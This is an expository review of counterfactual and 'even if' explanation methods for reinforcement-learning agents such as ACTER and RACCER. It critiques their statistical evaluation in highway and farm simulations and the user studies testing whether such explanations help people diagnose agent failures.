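| LOCAL_MAX | 44% | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| ACTER | 89% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

ACTER found a way to avoid far more of the crashes, and its action sequences avoided them more reliably when conditions were resampled, although nobody measured how often the original actions would have crashed under the same resampling. However, it changed an average of 1.5 actions instead of one.

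Much of ACTER's lead in the first column comes from having more alternatives to try. The other methods could change only one action in one chosen state, which left them at most four alternatives per crash, while ACTER could try hundreds. The results therefore show that a wider search finds more answers, but not that the search has to be evolutionary. A random search with the same number of attempts would have tested whether the evolutionary method helps.

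Each method's average certainty score covers only the crashes it solved, about 220 for ACTER and 37 for CERTAIN. ACTER probably also solved harder cases, which would tend to lower its average, so its lead on certainty is more convincing than it might look.

Gajcin and Dusparic conclude from the success of UNCERTAIN that the actions responsible for highway crashes were ones the agent was unsure about. Another explanation is that changing an earlier action may leave more time to get out of the way. The two methods that solved the most crashes, UNCERTAIN and LOCAL_MAX, also changed the earliest actions. If the program used the weights above, the recency scores imply that their successful changes came on average 3.8 and 4.7 decisions before the crash, compared with 1.4 for CERTAIN, 1.8 for LOCAL_MIN and 2.7 for HIGHLIGHTS. Separating the two explanations would require comparing certain and uncertain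 decisions at the same distance from the crash.

On the farm, ACTER found a valid sequence for every dead plant, HIGHLIGHTS for 92 percent and CERTAIN for 90 percent. LOCAL_MAX found one for 21 percent, and the other two methods found none. The plant often died because the agent hadn't harvested it in time, so one earlier harvest was usually enough to prevent this. ACTER still changed an average of 4.2 of the 10 actions. All methods scored 0 on stochastic certainty.

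Many of ACTER's changes on the farm were probably unnecessary. A simple check would be to undo each change in turn and rerun the episode. If the plant still survives, that change doesn't belong in the explanation.

### Several answers to one failure

A user in a hurry might prefer to avoid a crash by changing lanes, while another might prefer to slow down. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore introduce three measures of how varied a set of sequences is. Coverage is the average number of sequences per failure. Action diversity adds up the differences between the actions of each pair of sequences, and counterfactual property diversity adds up the differences between their scores on the five properties.

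| Highway | ACTER | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2.36 | 1.23 to 1.72 |
| Action diversity | 0.37 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Counterfactual property diversity | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.13 |

The coverage scores understate ACTER's advantage. CERTAIN solved only 15 percent of crashes, so its average of 1.72 sequences must cover only the crashes it solved. Over all crashes, ACTER averages about 2.1 sequences per crash and UNCERTAIN, the next best, about 0.8.

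The other two measures favour ACTER more than they should. Gajcin and Dusparic describe action diversity as an average distance, but the printed formula sums over pairs without dividing by the number of pairs, so a method that returns more sequences scores higher even if the sequences are no more varied. The comparison methods are also at a disadvantage because two of their alternatives for the same crash can differ in only one action out of five.

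On the farm, ACTER returned 2.04 sequences per failure, but their action diversity was only 0.09. The remedy there is to harvest earlier, which leaves little room for variety.

### A list of actions can't react

ACTER produces a fixed list of actions, which the simulated car follows whatever the traffic does. A driver would watch the road and adapt, which can greatly change the chance of avoiding a crash.

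Suppose the ego car brakes and the follower is slow to react with probability 0.1. A second later, the ego car can hold its speed or change lanes. Holding its speed leads to a crash if the follower is slow. Changing lanes avoids the crash 80 percent of the time if the follower is slow, but causes one 5 percent of the time if the follower is quick.

| What the ego car does after braking | Chance of avoiding a crash |
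|---|---|
| always holds its speed | 0.90 |
| always changes lanes | 0.935 |
| changes lanes only if the follower is slow | 0.98 |

ACTER can propose only the first two. Its stochastic certainty measures how well a list of actions works when the agent follows it without reacting to what happens, so it can underestimate what a driver who does react would achieve after the same first action.

A fixed list of actions is a problem even in the replay, because the actions that ACTER leaves unchanged were responses to the original situation and may make no sense in the new one. If the agent moved right two seconds before the crash and ACTER changes an earlier action to a move left, the list still contains the move right, which may take the car back into danger. ACTER then has to change that move too, although the DQN might never have chosen it from the new lane.

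An explainer can avoid this by changing one action and then returning control to the DQN. This requires querying the agent for its actions, but not its Q-values. It also answers the more specific question of whether this agent would have avoided the crash if it had made one decision differently.

Other methods, such as those of Tsirtsis and colleagues and Kazemi and colleagues, return a policy instead of a list. They need transition probabilities, while ACTER needs only a simulator it can reset.

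### Alternatives for continuous actions

A DQN has one output for each action, so it can't choose any insulin dose or engine thrust within a range. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for agents that can. It looks for actions that would have earned a higher total reward than the recorded ones while staying close to them. The distance between the two sequences is

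$$D = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \frac{|a_{t+i} - a'_{t+i}|}{|a_{t+i}| + \delta}$$

where $a$ is a recorded action, $a'$ its replacement and $\delta$ a small positive number that prevents division by zero. The formula measures changes relative to the recorded action. With $\delta = 0.01$, raising a dose from 1 to 1.1 units adds about 0.1 to the distance, but raising it from 0 to 0.1 adds 10. The method will therefore be reluctant to suggest an action where the agent did nothing.

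Instead of searching for a separate list for each episode, Dong and colleagues train a new policy on a set of recorded episodes. If $G$ is the total reward, the policy maximises the expected value of

$$G(\text{new episode}) - \lambda D$$

where $\lambda$ determines how much closeness matters. They train it with a modified version of TD3, an algorithm in which one network learns to output the action itself while two others estimate Q-values. TD3 uses the lower of the two estimates, which counters overestimation. The resulting policy always gives the same action in the same state, but it can respond if the episode takes an unexpected turn.

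Users can also specify states in which the policy must follow a fixed rule. In a diabetes example, a doctor's prescription requires 0.03 units of insulin whenever blood glucose falls below 100 mg/dL. The recorded hour of treatment earned a reward of 12.8, and the best alternative that followed the rule earned 13.7.

The researchers tested the method on agents trained with PPO, not DQNs, in simulated diabetes treatment and Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In Lunar Lander, the method found a better alternative for 81 percent of test episodes, compared with 61 percent for rerunning the original policy. With three different strengths of gravity, the figures were 82 and 50 percent. With a rule that switched the engines off in certain states, the method did worse than rerunning the policy, at 31 percent compared with 42 percent. Each Lunar Lander test set contained only 12 short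 episodes. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), a summary by Dong, gives a range of "over 50–80%" across both tasks.

These percentages don't measure how often the alternatives would succeed if the original conditions were replayed. In the diabetes tests, the method generated ten alternatives for each recorded episode and succeeded if at least one earned more. When outcomes are random, this can happen by luck. If we ran an unchanged policy ten more times from the same state, at least one rerun would beat the original about 91 percent of the time, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to be the best.

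A higher reward doesn't necessarily mean the agent avoided a failure, either. Another limitation, according to AIhub, is that the penalty for distance comes only at the end of an episode, so training gives little guidance about which action strayed too far, especially in long episodes.

### "Even if" explanations

A semifactual describes a change that would have made no difference, as in "even if the car had braked, it would still have crashed." *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, Jeromela and Dusparic, 2024) presented two algorithms that generate such explanations for an agent's choices. SGRL-Rewind changes the last few actions, and SGRL-Advance looks at what the agent could do next.

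Both use NSGA-II, with validity as a constraint. The 2024 paper counts a state as valid if the agent takes the same action there as in the original state. Gajcin's thesis requires only that the agent still doesn't take the action the user asked about, since users usually ask why the agent didn't do something. For example, if a user asks why a car didn't brake, a state in which it speeds up is valid even if it held its speed in the original state.

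The objectives are closeness in time, fidelity to the agent's preferences, stochastic certainty and exceptionality. Exceptionality is supposed to favour surprising events, but as printed it rewards paths made up of likely transitions.

Gajcin and colleagues tested the algorithms on DQNs in Stochastic GridWorld and Frozen Lake, with a horizon of three actions. Both algorithms found semifactuals for 87 percent of states in GridWorld and for every state in Frozen Lake. S-GEN, a method for models that make a single prediction, found them for 83 percent of states in GridWorld and 80 percent in Frozen Lake. In a study with 90 people, participants correctly predicted the agent's next action 78 percent of the time with explanations from SGRL-Advance, 75 percent with SGRL-Rewind and 69 percent with S-GEN. These differences were not statistically significant.

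These experiments explain choices, but the definition allows any function of the state as the outcome, including a failure function. Every sequence that still crashes in ACTER's replay is a semifactual about a failure, but ACTER discards these sequences. They could help a developer find the last chance to avoid a crash. With five actions, there are 25 ways to make the last two decisions. If all 25 end in a crash, no choice in those two decisions would have prevented it in that episode, and the developer would need to look at earlier decisions.

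Bekkemoen and Langseth (2025), in *Outcome-Based Semifactuals for Reinforcement Learning*, ask how long an agent could have kept repeating its current action without lowering its expected return. They simulate the episode forward to find the last state where it still could, which is when the agent has to switch. Across six environments, they used the method to improve the agents' performance and reduce how often they switched actions.

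For a driving agent, this could show how long the car could have held its speed before it had to brake. But the test uses expected return, so KEEP would also pass in the invented episode with the neighbour and the follower, despite the higher risk of a crash.

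## How is an explanation tested when every rerun differs?

To check the claim that braking would have avoided a crash, an explainer can return to the moment of the decision in a simulator and make the car brake. The simulator can repeat the traffic from the original drive or sample new traffic, and these two tests can give very different results.

### What each test establishes

In the invented episode, a single replay of the crash that followed KEEP shows whether BRAKE would have avoided it. In resampled runs, BRAKE avoids a crash 90 percent of the time.

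If the follower was slow on the original drive, BRAKE fails the replay but still has a stochastic certainty of 0.9. An action can also pass the replay but have a low stochastic certainty. Suppose the car had a third option, SWERVE, which works only if the next lane has a gap, as it does in three drives out of ten.

| Action and original drive | Replayed conditions | Share of resampled runs without a crash |
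|---|---|---|
| BRAKE, follower was quick | no crash | 0.9 |
| BRAKE, follower was slow | crash | 0.9 |
| SWERVE, gap was there | no crash | 0.3 |

Someone who hears that the agent "should have braked" will probably assume both that braking would have avoided this crash and that braking is good advice for similar situations.

A replay has no sampling error, but a large search can find sequences that pass it by luck. If 300 useless sequences each had an independent 1 percent chance of avoiding the other cars in the replay, the chance that at least one passed would be 95 percent. Resampled runs would show that such a sequence usually fails.

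### The zeros on the farm

In ACTER's farm experiment, Gajcin and Dusparic report a valid sequence for all 62 dead plants but a stochastic certainty of 0.0. Taken literally, this means that every sequence saved the plant in the original weather and almost none did in new weather. The three other methods that found any sequences on the farm also scored 0.0, so the printed results show a tie there, although Gajcin and Dusparic claim that ACTER has the best stochastic certainty in both environments.

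The zeros are hard to believe. The DQN's plants survived in 1,938 of 2,000 episodes, so the weather doesn't usually kill them. Gajcin and Dusparic also write that harvesting earlier was often enough to prevent the failure, and this remedy shouldn't depend much on the weather. The same column of results has at least one other error. It lists a recency of 35 for ACTER, but recency cannot exceed 1.

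The program may have printed $1 - S_t$, the quantity that the search minimises, in which case 0.0 would mean that the sequences always worked. Or the resampled runs may have counted a harvested plant as a dead one. The preprint doesn't give enough detail to tell whether either explanation is right, but Gajcin and Dusparic published their code, so other researchers could check by rerunning the experiment. Until someone does, the farm results are not evidence that ACTER's sequences are dependable or that they are fragile.

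Gajcin's thesis does not resolve the problem. It tests two later versions of RACCER, RACCER-Rewind and RACCER-Advance, in a farm environment with slightly different actions. It reports a validity of 1.0 for both, with a stochastic certainty of 0.25 and 0.28, respectively. In the highway environment, their certainty is 0.80 and 0.81. The thesis defines certainty as the share of runs in which the agent chooses the target action, whether or not the plant survives, so these figures neither replicate nor correct ACTER's result.

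The thesis shows how perfect validity can occur with low certainty. Both versions run each candidate sequence ten times with fresh random draws and keep any resulting state in which the agent chooses the target action, so one success is enough. A sequence that succeeds a quarter of the time has a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten runs, and a sequence that succeeds one time in twenty still has a 40 percent chance.

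### Rerunning the original actions

BRAKE has a certainty of 0.9, meaning that it avoids a crash in 90 percent of resampled runs, but KEEP, the original action, avoids one in 80 percent. The certainty therefore overstates the evidence for braking, which improves the chance of avoiding a crash by only 10 percentage points. To measure this improvement, an explainer must also rerun the original action under the same resampled conditions as a control.

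The control is necessary because explainers choose episodes that ended badly. KEEP led to a crash in every crash report, so when the traffic is drawn again, almost any action will look better, including KEEP itself. Without the replay test, a search could return the original action unchanged and report a certainty of 0.8.

ACTER's sequences avoided a crash in 85 percent of resampled runs on the highway, but the preprint doesn't report how often the sequences that failed would avoid one if they were resampled too. ACTER's changes would have improved the rate by 5 percentage points if the failed sequences avoided a crash in 80 percent of reruns, and by 55 points if they did so in 30 percent. The DQN's overall crash rate of about 25 percent can't substitute for the missing figure, because the reruns start five decisions before a crash, when the car may already be in danger.

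Comparing ACTER with the other methods in the experiment only partly makes up for the lack of a control. UNCERTAIN's certainty of 0.75 suggests that ACTER's sequences were more dependable than sequences with one changed action, but it doesn't show how much either improved on changing nothing.

An explainer also has to decide what to rerun. The original list of actions is the natural comparison for an alternative list, but neither list can react to new traffic, as the DQN can. Suppose replaying the original list leads to a crash in 40 percent of resampled runs, replaying the alternative in 20 percent, and letting the DQN choose again in 15 percent. The alternative is then better than the original list but worse than the agent it is supposed to correct, and a developer who wants to improve the agent needs both comparisons.

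A further control is to change the same number of actions at random. If random changes help as much as the ones in the explanation, the search hasn't found anything special about the actions it picked.

### Ten successes in ten runs

Gajcin estimates stochastic certainty from ten runs per sequence, and the ACTER preprint does not say how many runs it used. Ten successes in ten runs do not mean that a sequence always works. If a sequence succeeds in all $n$ runs, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on its true success rate is

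$$0.05^{1/n}$$

If a sequence succeeds in all ten runs, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on its success rate is 0.74, because a sequence with a lower rate would succeed every time in less than 5 percent of such ten-run tests. Raising the bound to 0.95 would take 59 runs without a failure.

This bound applies to a sequence that the explainer chose before seeing the results. A search tries many sequences and tends to keep the ones that score well. Suppose it tries 50 independent candidates, each of which truly succeeds 70 percent of the time. The chance that a given candidate scores ten out of ten is $0.7^{10}$, or about 2.8 percent, but the chance that at least one does is

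$$1 - (1 - 0.7^{10})^{50} \approx 0.76$$

The best score among the 50 averages about 0.98, although no candidate's true score is above 0.7. ACTER can try about 300 sequences per crash on the highway, and the newer versions of RACCER can try about 600 per question. Many of these sequences share actions, so they are not independent. The bias is therefore probably smaller than this calculation suggests, but it still makes the best score too high on average.

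The explainer can correct this bias by testing the selected sequence again with random draws that the search never used. A sequence with a true success rate of 0.7 will then score about 0.7 on average, however lucky it was during the search. These fresh runs add little computation because only the selected sequence needs them. The bias returns if the explainer tests several sequences on the fresh runs and reports only the best.

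Neither the ACTER preprint nor Gajcin's account of the RACCER experiments describes such fresh runs. If the reported scores come from the search itself, the highway comparison favours ACTER, because ACTER searches for sequences with high certainty, while the competing methods keep every sequence that passes the replay. Some of the gap between 0.85 and 0.75 could then be due to chance.

The newer versions of RACCER use the same ten runs to check whether a sequence yields a valid state and to measure how certain it is. A sequence with a true success rate of one in twenty yields an explanation only if it succeeds at least once in those runs. The sequences that do so have an average measured certainty of about 0.12, more than twice the true value of 0.05.

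Measuring an improvement takes more runs than measuring a success rate. With $n$ independent runs each of KEEP and BRAKE, the standard error of the difference between their crash rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9}{n}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With ten runs of each action, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.16, larger than the true difference of 0.1. About 200 runs of each action would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level.

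More runs make the result for one failure more precise, but they don't show how a method would do on other failures. On the farm, HIGHLIGHTS found an answer for 92 percent of the dead plants and CERTAIN for 90 percent, a difference of one plant out of 62. On the highway, ACTER solved 89 percent of 247 crashes and UNCERTAIN solved 53 percent, a difference much too large to be due to chance. But all 247 crashes came from one trained DQN, so the results don't show how much these figures would vary between networks.

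### A test for rare failures

Programmers face a similar problem when they test any program that makes random choices. Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo (2025), in *ProbTest*, propose a method that calculates how many times to run such a test. The tester specifies a condition that each run should meet, a ceiling $p$ on how often the program may violate it, and an error probability $\varepsilon$. The method then finds the smallest number of runs $k$ for which

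$$(1-p)^k + p^k < \varepsilon$$

The left side is the chance that $k$ runs all have the same result, if violations occur with probability $p$. The formula comes from the coupon collector's problem, which is to find how many random draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. Here the two kinds are runs that meet the condition and runs that violate it. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a ceiling of 1 percent requires 299 runs and a ceiling of 0.1 percent requires 2,995. The program passes only if every run meets the condition.

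Christensen and colleagues tried the method on agents that learned with a table of Q-values, not a DQN, in Frozen Lake and a cliff-walking game. They first estimated each agent's true violation rate from 100,000 runs, then repeated the test 100 times. One Frozen Lake agent took too many steps in about 0.2 percent of runs, twice the ceiling, and the test detected this 99 times out of 100. It detected the problem every time in the two cases with higher violation rates, 0.7 and 6 percent.

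This test suits claims such as "with these actions, the car crashes less than once in a hundred drives". If the true crash rate were 1 percent or more, the sequence would pass all 299 runs less than 5 percent of the time. The calculation gives only the chance that a bad program passes, although Christensen and colleagues describe a pass as showing that the property holds with probability $1-\varepsilon$. The chance that a passing program is good also depends on how common bad programs are.

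A failed test is harder to interpret, because a single crash fails it and a sequence with an acceptable crash rate can easily crash once. With a ceiling of 20 percent, the test requires 14 runs. BRAKE crashes 10 percent of the time, but it has only a 23 percent chance of completing 14 runs without a crash. The test also doesn't estimate the crash rate or compare two sequences, so it can't replace the control.

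### Failures without an answer

Average certainty usually covers only the failures for which a method found an answer, so a method that answers only easy cases can score well. One correction is to count every unanswered failure as 0. If all answered failures have equal weight in the average, this is the same as multiplying the average certainty by the share of failures answered.

For the highway, this gives $0.89 \times 0.85 = 0.76$ for ACTER and $0.53 \times 0.75 = 0.40$ for UNCERTAIN, the next best. LOCAL_MAX has a slightly higher certainty than UNCERTAIN, at 0.76, but it solved fewer crashes, so its product is only 0.33. ACTER's lead over UNCERTAIN grows from 0.10 in certainty alone to 0.36 in the product.

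The correction also changes the order of the three versions of RACCER in the thesis's Frozen Lake experiment:

| Method | Questions answered | Stochastic certainty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACCER with tree search | 80.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71.4% | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| RACCER-Advance | 81.4% | 0.59 | 0.48 |

RACCER-Rewind has the highest certainty, but RACCER-Advance comes out ahead because it answers more questions.

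Discarding invalid answers can hide a weakness in the same way. GANterfactual-RL's validity in GridWorld rose from 0.58 in the 2023 RACCER preprint to 1.0 in the thesis, where it answers only 18 percent of the questions. The agents are different, but part of the increase comes from a change in scoring, because invalid states in the thesis lower the share of questions answered instead of the validity.

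Counting an unsolved failure as 0 is too harsh a way to measure how much the explanations help. When a method finds no answer, the user still has the original actions, which might often succeed under resampled conditions. It is more accurate to average the improvement over the control, counting unsolved failures as no improvement. For example, if the original highway sequences would have avoided a crash in half of the resampled runs, the average improvement would be $0.89 \times 0.35 = 0.31$ for ACTER and $0.53 \times 0.25 = 0.13$ for UNCERTAIN. This calculation assumes the same control rate for the crashes that each method solved, whereas a real test would measure the rate for each crash.

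### When the simulator is wrong

All of these tests take the simulator's behaviour for granted. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show what can go wrong even when the calculations are exact. They used a simplified model of the traffic in highway-env to build shields, which are programs that block an agent's dangerous actions. For every state and action in the model, they calculated the probability of an eventual safety violation if the agent behaved as safely as possible afterwards. On the highway, the shield was meant to keep the car at least 20 metres from other vehicles, and it permitted only actions with no risk in the model.

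The shielded car still crashed a few times during training on a three-lane road where the agent could change its speed. Rieder and colleagues attribute these crashes to inaccuracies in the traffic model. The agents learned with PPO, but a DQN behind the same shield would have relied on the same traffic model.

The method explains the shield with decision trees, which sort states by features such as the distance to the next car. The top-level tree classifies every state exactly as the risk calculation does, so the explanation is faithful to the model, but the model can still be wrong about the road. The road in this experiment was a simulator, so a model of real traffic would probably have larger errors.

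More runs reduce sampling error but don't correct a simulator's wrong assumptions. Suppose real followers are slow to react 25 percent of the time, but the simulator assumes 10 percent. A million simulated runs would give a very precise estimate of 10 percent for BRAKE's crash rate, but the rate on the road would be 25 percent, higher than KEEP's 20 percent.

An explainer who doesn't know the true rate can still report how wrong the simulator would have to be to reverse the advice. In the invented episode, BRAKE is safer as long as followers react slowly less often than neighbours cut in. If the cut-in rate of 20 percent is right, slow reactions would also have to reach 20 percent, twice the simulator's rate, before BRAKE lost its advantage. Recordings of real traffic might rule that out even if they can't determine the exact rate.

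### A worked test

Suppose a developer has 100 reports of simulated crashes after KEEP and wants to test BRAKE as the explanation.

1. Before searching for alternatives, the developer fixes the rules. The failure function marks collisions, and each run continues beyond the time of the original crash, so that a delayed collision also counts. The other drivers can react to the ego car. Resampling redraws everything that the agent couldn't observe, including the types of the other drivers.

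2. The developer sets aside some random seeds for the final test and uses only the others during the search. If there are several alternatives, a rule fixed in advance determines which one goes forward.

3. The developer replays each crash with BRAKE. On average, the follower was quick in 90 of the 100 crashes, and BRAKE avoids those. In the other 10, BRAKE also ends in a crash, so they count as unsolved.

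4. The developer runs KEEP and BRAKE under the same 1,000 resampled conditions, using the reserved seeds. The expected results are:

| | BRAKE avoids a crash | BRAKE crashes |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP avoids a crash | 720 | 80 |
| KEEP crashes | 180 | 20 |

5. Braking prevents 180 crashes and causes 80, an improvement of 10 percentage points. The standard error is about 1.6 points, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 13.

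6. To evaluate the method over all 100 crashes, the developer counts an improvement of 10 points for the 90 solved crashes and none for the other 10. The average is 9 points.

7. The developer repeats the resampled runs with different assumptions about the followers. If 5 percent of them are slow, braking improves the result by 15 points. At 20 percent the improvement disappears, and at 30 percent braking makes the result 10 points worse.

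Using the same conditions for both actions in step 4 shows how often braking causes a crash, which can't be determined from two separate crash rates. It can also make the comparison more precise. When low sun dazzles both drivers, KEEP and BRAKE more often lead to crashes under the same conditions, and the paired test needs about 16 percent fewer runs than a test with separate draws. When the drivers are independent, pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

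One set of resampled runs is enough for the invented episode because every crash in it starts from the same state. Real crashes start from different states, so each needs its own runs. Gajcin measured about 0.6 seconds for ten actions in highway-env. At that speed, 1,000 paired runs of five actions would take about 10 minutes per crash, or 41 hours for the 247 crashes in ACTER's experiment. Estimating only the average improvement over many crashes takes far fewer runs per crash, because the errors in the individual estimates partly cancel out. With 20 paired runs per crash, the experiment would take less than an hour.

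If the follower reacted quickly on a given drive, the developer can report that braking would have avoided the crash in the simulator. In similar situations, braking reduces the risk of a crash from about 20 to 10 percent, but it also causes a crash in about 10 percent of cases where keeping speed would have been safe. Its advantage disappears if one follower in five is slow to react.

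## Do these explanations help people diagnose failures?

A simulator can show how often a proposed alternative works, but not whether reading about it helps people understand a crash. Researchers have therefore shown explanations to people and tested what they learned, but only ACTER's study asked participants to diagnose crashes.

### Finding the mistake behind a crash

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ACTER, which reruns the last few decisions before a failure with different actions, on 60 people recruited through the online platform Prolific. Everyone first saw ten highway crashes with explanations. One group was shown which of the car's actions to change and what the car should have done instead, while the other was shown only which action to change. Both groups then saw ten new crashes without explanations, and had to identify the action to change and say how to prevent the crash. A display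 error made one of the new crashes unusable.

| | Saw the alternative action | Saw only which action mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Found the action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected the failure | 17.03% | 18.5% |

These percentages are consistent with two groups of 30 people and 270 answers per group. If so, the first group found the action 115 times and corrected 46 failures, while the second found it 114 times and corrected 50. Neither difference was significant.

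ACTER looks back over five decisions with four alternatives each. Someone guessing at random would pick the right decision to change 20 percent of the time, and both the right decision and the right alternative 5 percent of the time. Both groups did better than that, but no group took the test without seeing explanations, so their success may have come from the explanations or from what they already knew about traffic.

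The participants had to diagnose new crashes from what they remembered of ten earlier ones, whereas a developer investigating a crash would have its explanation at hand. The study therefore suggests that seeing the alternative actions doesn't teach people to diagnose other crashes, but it doesn't test whether an explanation helps someone repair the agent whose crash it explains.

The study could also have missed a modest benefit. If the answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in how often people found the action would run from about −8 to +9 percentage points. Answers from the same person are probably related, which would make the interval wider.

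Gajcin and Dusparic chose test crashes that only one alternative sequence would have prevented. This makes the answers easy to mark, but many crashes have several remedies, and those with only one are probably harder to diagnose. If the researchers marked answers by replaying the crash, they may also have rejected sensible answers. For example, if the follower in the invented episode was slow but the next lane had a gap, only SWERVE would have worked. A participant who answered BRAKE would then get no credit, although braking avoids a crash in 90 percent of similar situations and swerving in only 30 percent.

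### More confident, but no more accurate

After the test, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5. Those who had seen the alternative actions found the explanations significantly more useful (p = 0.0348), detailed (p = 0.0085) and actionable (p = 0.0465). They also reported more confidence in their understanding of the agent (p = 0.0342). Ratings of satisfaction, completeness, reliability and trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

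Some of this is unsurprising, because an explanation that includes what the car should have done is more detailed and actionable by design. The added confidence is more troubling, since these participants were no better at finding or correcting mistakes. Gajcin and Dusparic worry that people might rely on a system without truly understanding it. They note that earlier research found similar false confidence among people shown counterfactual explanations of single predictions.

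The evidence is weak. Gajcin and Dusparic ran eight one-tailed tests on the ratings. A simple correction for multiple tests would require p to be below 0.00625, and none of the results meets this threshold. Participants also rated their confidence only at the end, so we can't tell whether the most confident people made the most mistakes. Asking how sure they were of each answer would show this. If people were 60 percent sure of their corrections on average but got only 17 percent right, they would be overconfident by 43 points.

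### Predicting what an agent will do

RACCER explains an agent's choice by finding a reachable state in which the agent would choose differently. Gajcin and Dusparic ran a study in Stochastic GridWorld to compare it with GANterfactual-RL, which generates such states with a neural network. They recruited 153 people and kept the 121 who passed attention checks, 63 in the RACCER group and 58 in the GANterfactual-RL group.

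Participants studied two agents in turn. For each agent, they saw ten states, each with the action the agent took and two counterfactual states, one in which it would have chopped down an obstacle and one in which it would have shot the dragon. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations. Participants shown RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.19 percent of the time, compared with 70.94 percent for those shown GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185), a difference of about one prediction in 20.

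This could mean that RACCER helped people or that GANterfactual-RL misled them, because no group made predictions without seeing explanations. The researchers selected realistic examples but do not report checking whether the agent would take the stated action in them. In their earlier tests on this game, the agent did so in only 58 percent of the states GANterfactual-RL generated, so some participants may have learned from false examples.

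The same participants also said which of the two agents they would use to keep costs low and which to finish quickly. One agent usually went around walls to save costs, and the other chopped through them to save time. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17 percent of the time and the GANterfactual-RL group 58.62 percent (p = 0.6509), compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Gajcin suggests that explanations of single decisions may help people more with predicting one action than with judging an agent's overall preferences.

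In the study of semifactual ("even if") explanations in Gajcin's thesis, 90 participants also had to predict an agent's actions. They were in three groups, one for each method, and each person saw nine examples first.

None of the differences between the methods was significant. But the largest gap, 9 points, is wider than the 5-point gap in the RACCER study, which had about twice as many people per group. The semifactual result is therefore inconclusive, and a larger study might find a benefit.

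### Finding what an agent can't see

People did much better when they had to identify a flaw that affected everything an agent did. Olson and colleagues trained two A3C agents to play Space Invaders, and masked part of the screen so that one of them could not see its own ship. Both agents scored about the same, so people could not identify the flaw from the scores.

Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game for five minutes and watched a video of each agent. They said which agent was malfunctioning and which object it couldn't see. They then examined 20 game screens with explanations and answered both questions again.

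Half of the participants saw generated versions of the game screen, changed slightly to show when the agent would act differently. The other half saw real game screens. For each original screen, a program searched 25 million recorded screens for the most similar one in which the agent acted differently.

| | Generated pictures | Real game screens |
|---|---|---|
| Found the flawed agent before explanations | 57% | 63% |
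| Found the flawed agent after explanations | 90% | 47% |
| Named the flaw before explanations | 0% | 0% |
| Named the flaw after explanations | 60% | 17% |

A guess would get both the agent and its flaw right 12.5 percent of the time, so the real screens barely helped. According to one passage in the paper, both kinds of explanation significantly improved people's ability to find the flawed agent. But by the paper's own counts, the number of people who found it fell from 19 to 14 out of 30 after they saw real screens.

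The real screens often differed from the original in many ways at once, which confused participants. In the generated pictures, the flawed agent's ship never moved, and seeing this repeatedly helped people find the flaw. Before they answered again, participants in both groups also saw a chart of which objects they thought each agent paid attention to. The chart may account for part of the improvement from 57 to 90 percent, but not for the difference between the groups.

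A separate group of 30 people rated how real the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 6. The generated pictures were more useful than real screens even though they looked less realistic, with an average rating of 4.00 compared with 4.97.

The generated pictures were useful even though, in later tests on the same two agents, fewer than one in five pictures from this method led the agent to take the intended action. They could still reveal the flaw because they left the ship in place. So if an explanation helps people spot a flaw, that isn't evidence that it predicts the agent's actions correctly.

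The GANterfactual-RL study included a control group that saw no explanations. Participants saw five states from each of three Pacman agents and had to identify the object that mattered most to each agent's strategy, such as ghosts or power pills. The average score out of three was 0.8 without explanations, 1.18 with pictures from Olson and colleagues' method and 1.65 with GANterfactual-RL. The difference between GANterfactual-RL and no explanations was significant (p = 0.001).

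That difference may be partly due to how the researchers excluded participants. One of their rules removed people who had not looked at any counterfactual pictures, and it could only apply to the groups that received them. The GANterfactual-RL group shrank from 30 to 23, while the group without explanations kept all 30. The remaining 23 may have been more careful on average.

The explanations did not help participants choose the best agent for a given goal. This may be partly because people tend to assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, whereas in Pacman an aggressive agent can earn large rewards by eating blue ghosts.

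Participants who saw GANterfactual-RL's pictures understood the agents better than those who saw none, but they were no more satisfied. In ACTER's study, people preferred the fuller explanations but learned no more from them. Satisfaction ratings therefore can't replace tests of understanding.

### Why the results differ

To predict an agent's action, people need to know its habits, which a few examples can reveal. If an agent goes around walls in ten examples, it will probably do so in the eleventh. RACCER's study made prediction easier by drawing the examples and test questions from the same set of 20 important states.

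Diagnosing a crash also requires working out how the other cars would have moved if the ego car had acted differently. Braking may prevent one crash and cause another, depending on the car behind, so explanations of ten crashes may be little help in diagnosing the next one. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest a similar reason for their result, which is that their participants had to connect several states and actions with an outcome, whereas earlier studies explained one state at a time. They also think non-experts may need other kinds of explanation alongside counterfactuals.

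The prediction scores in RACCER's study may depend on GridWorld's simple rules. In complex games, agents can succeed in ways that people don't expect. Olson and colleagues decided against a prediction task because earlier research had found that people sometimes predicted actions less accurately than random guessing would, even with explanations.

### Did anyone see how likely the alternative was to work?

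The published descriptions of these studies don't mention telling participants how likely an alternative was to work. On the highway, ACTER's sequences avoided a crash in 85 percent of resampled runs on average. A participant who saw only the alternative action could easily assume it would always work.

RACCER estimates how often the agent would choose the target action. Gajcin and Dusparic call this estimate additional information for the user, but they mention only the counterfactual states and the actions that go with them when describing the study.

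An experiment could test whether showing crash rates reduces false confidence. One group would read that braking would have avoided a crash. Another would also read that similar situations end in a crash 10 percent of the time after braking and 20 percent of the time after keeping speed. Both groups would then predict the results of braking in new situations and say how sure they were. If the rates help, the second group's confidence should be closer to its accuracy. The experiment should also measure how well each group diagnoses crashes, because the extra numbers could make the explanation harder to use.

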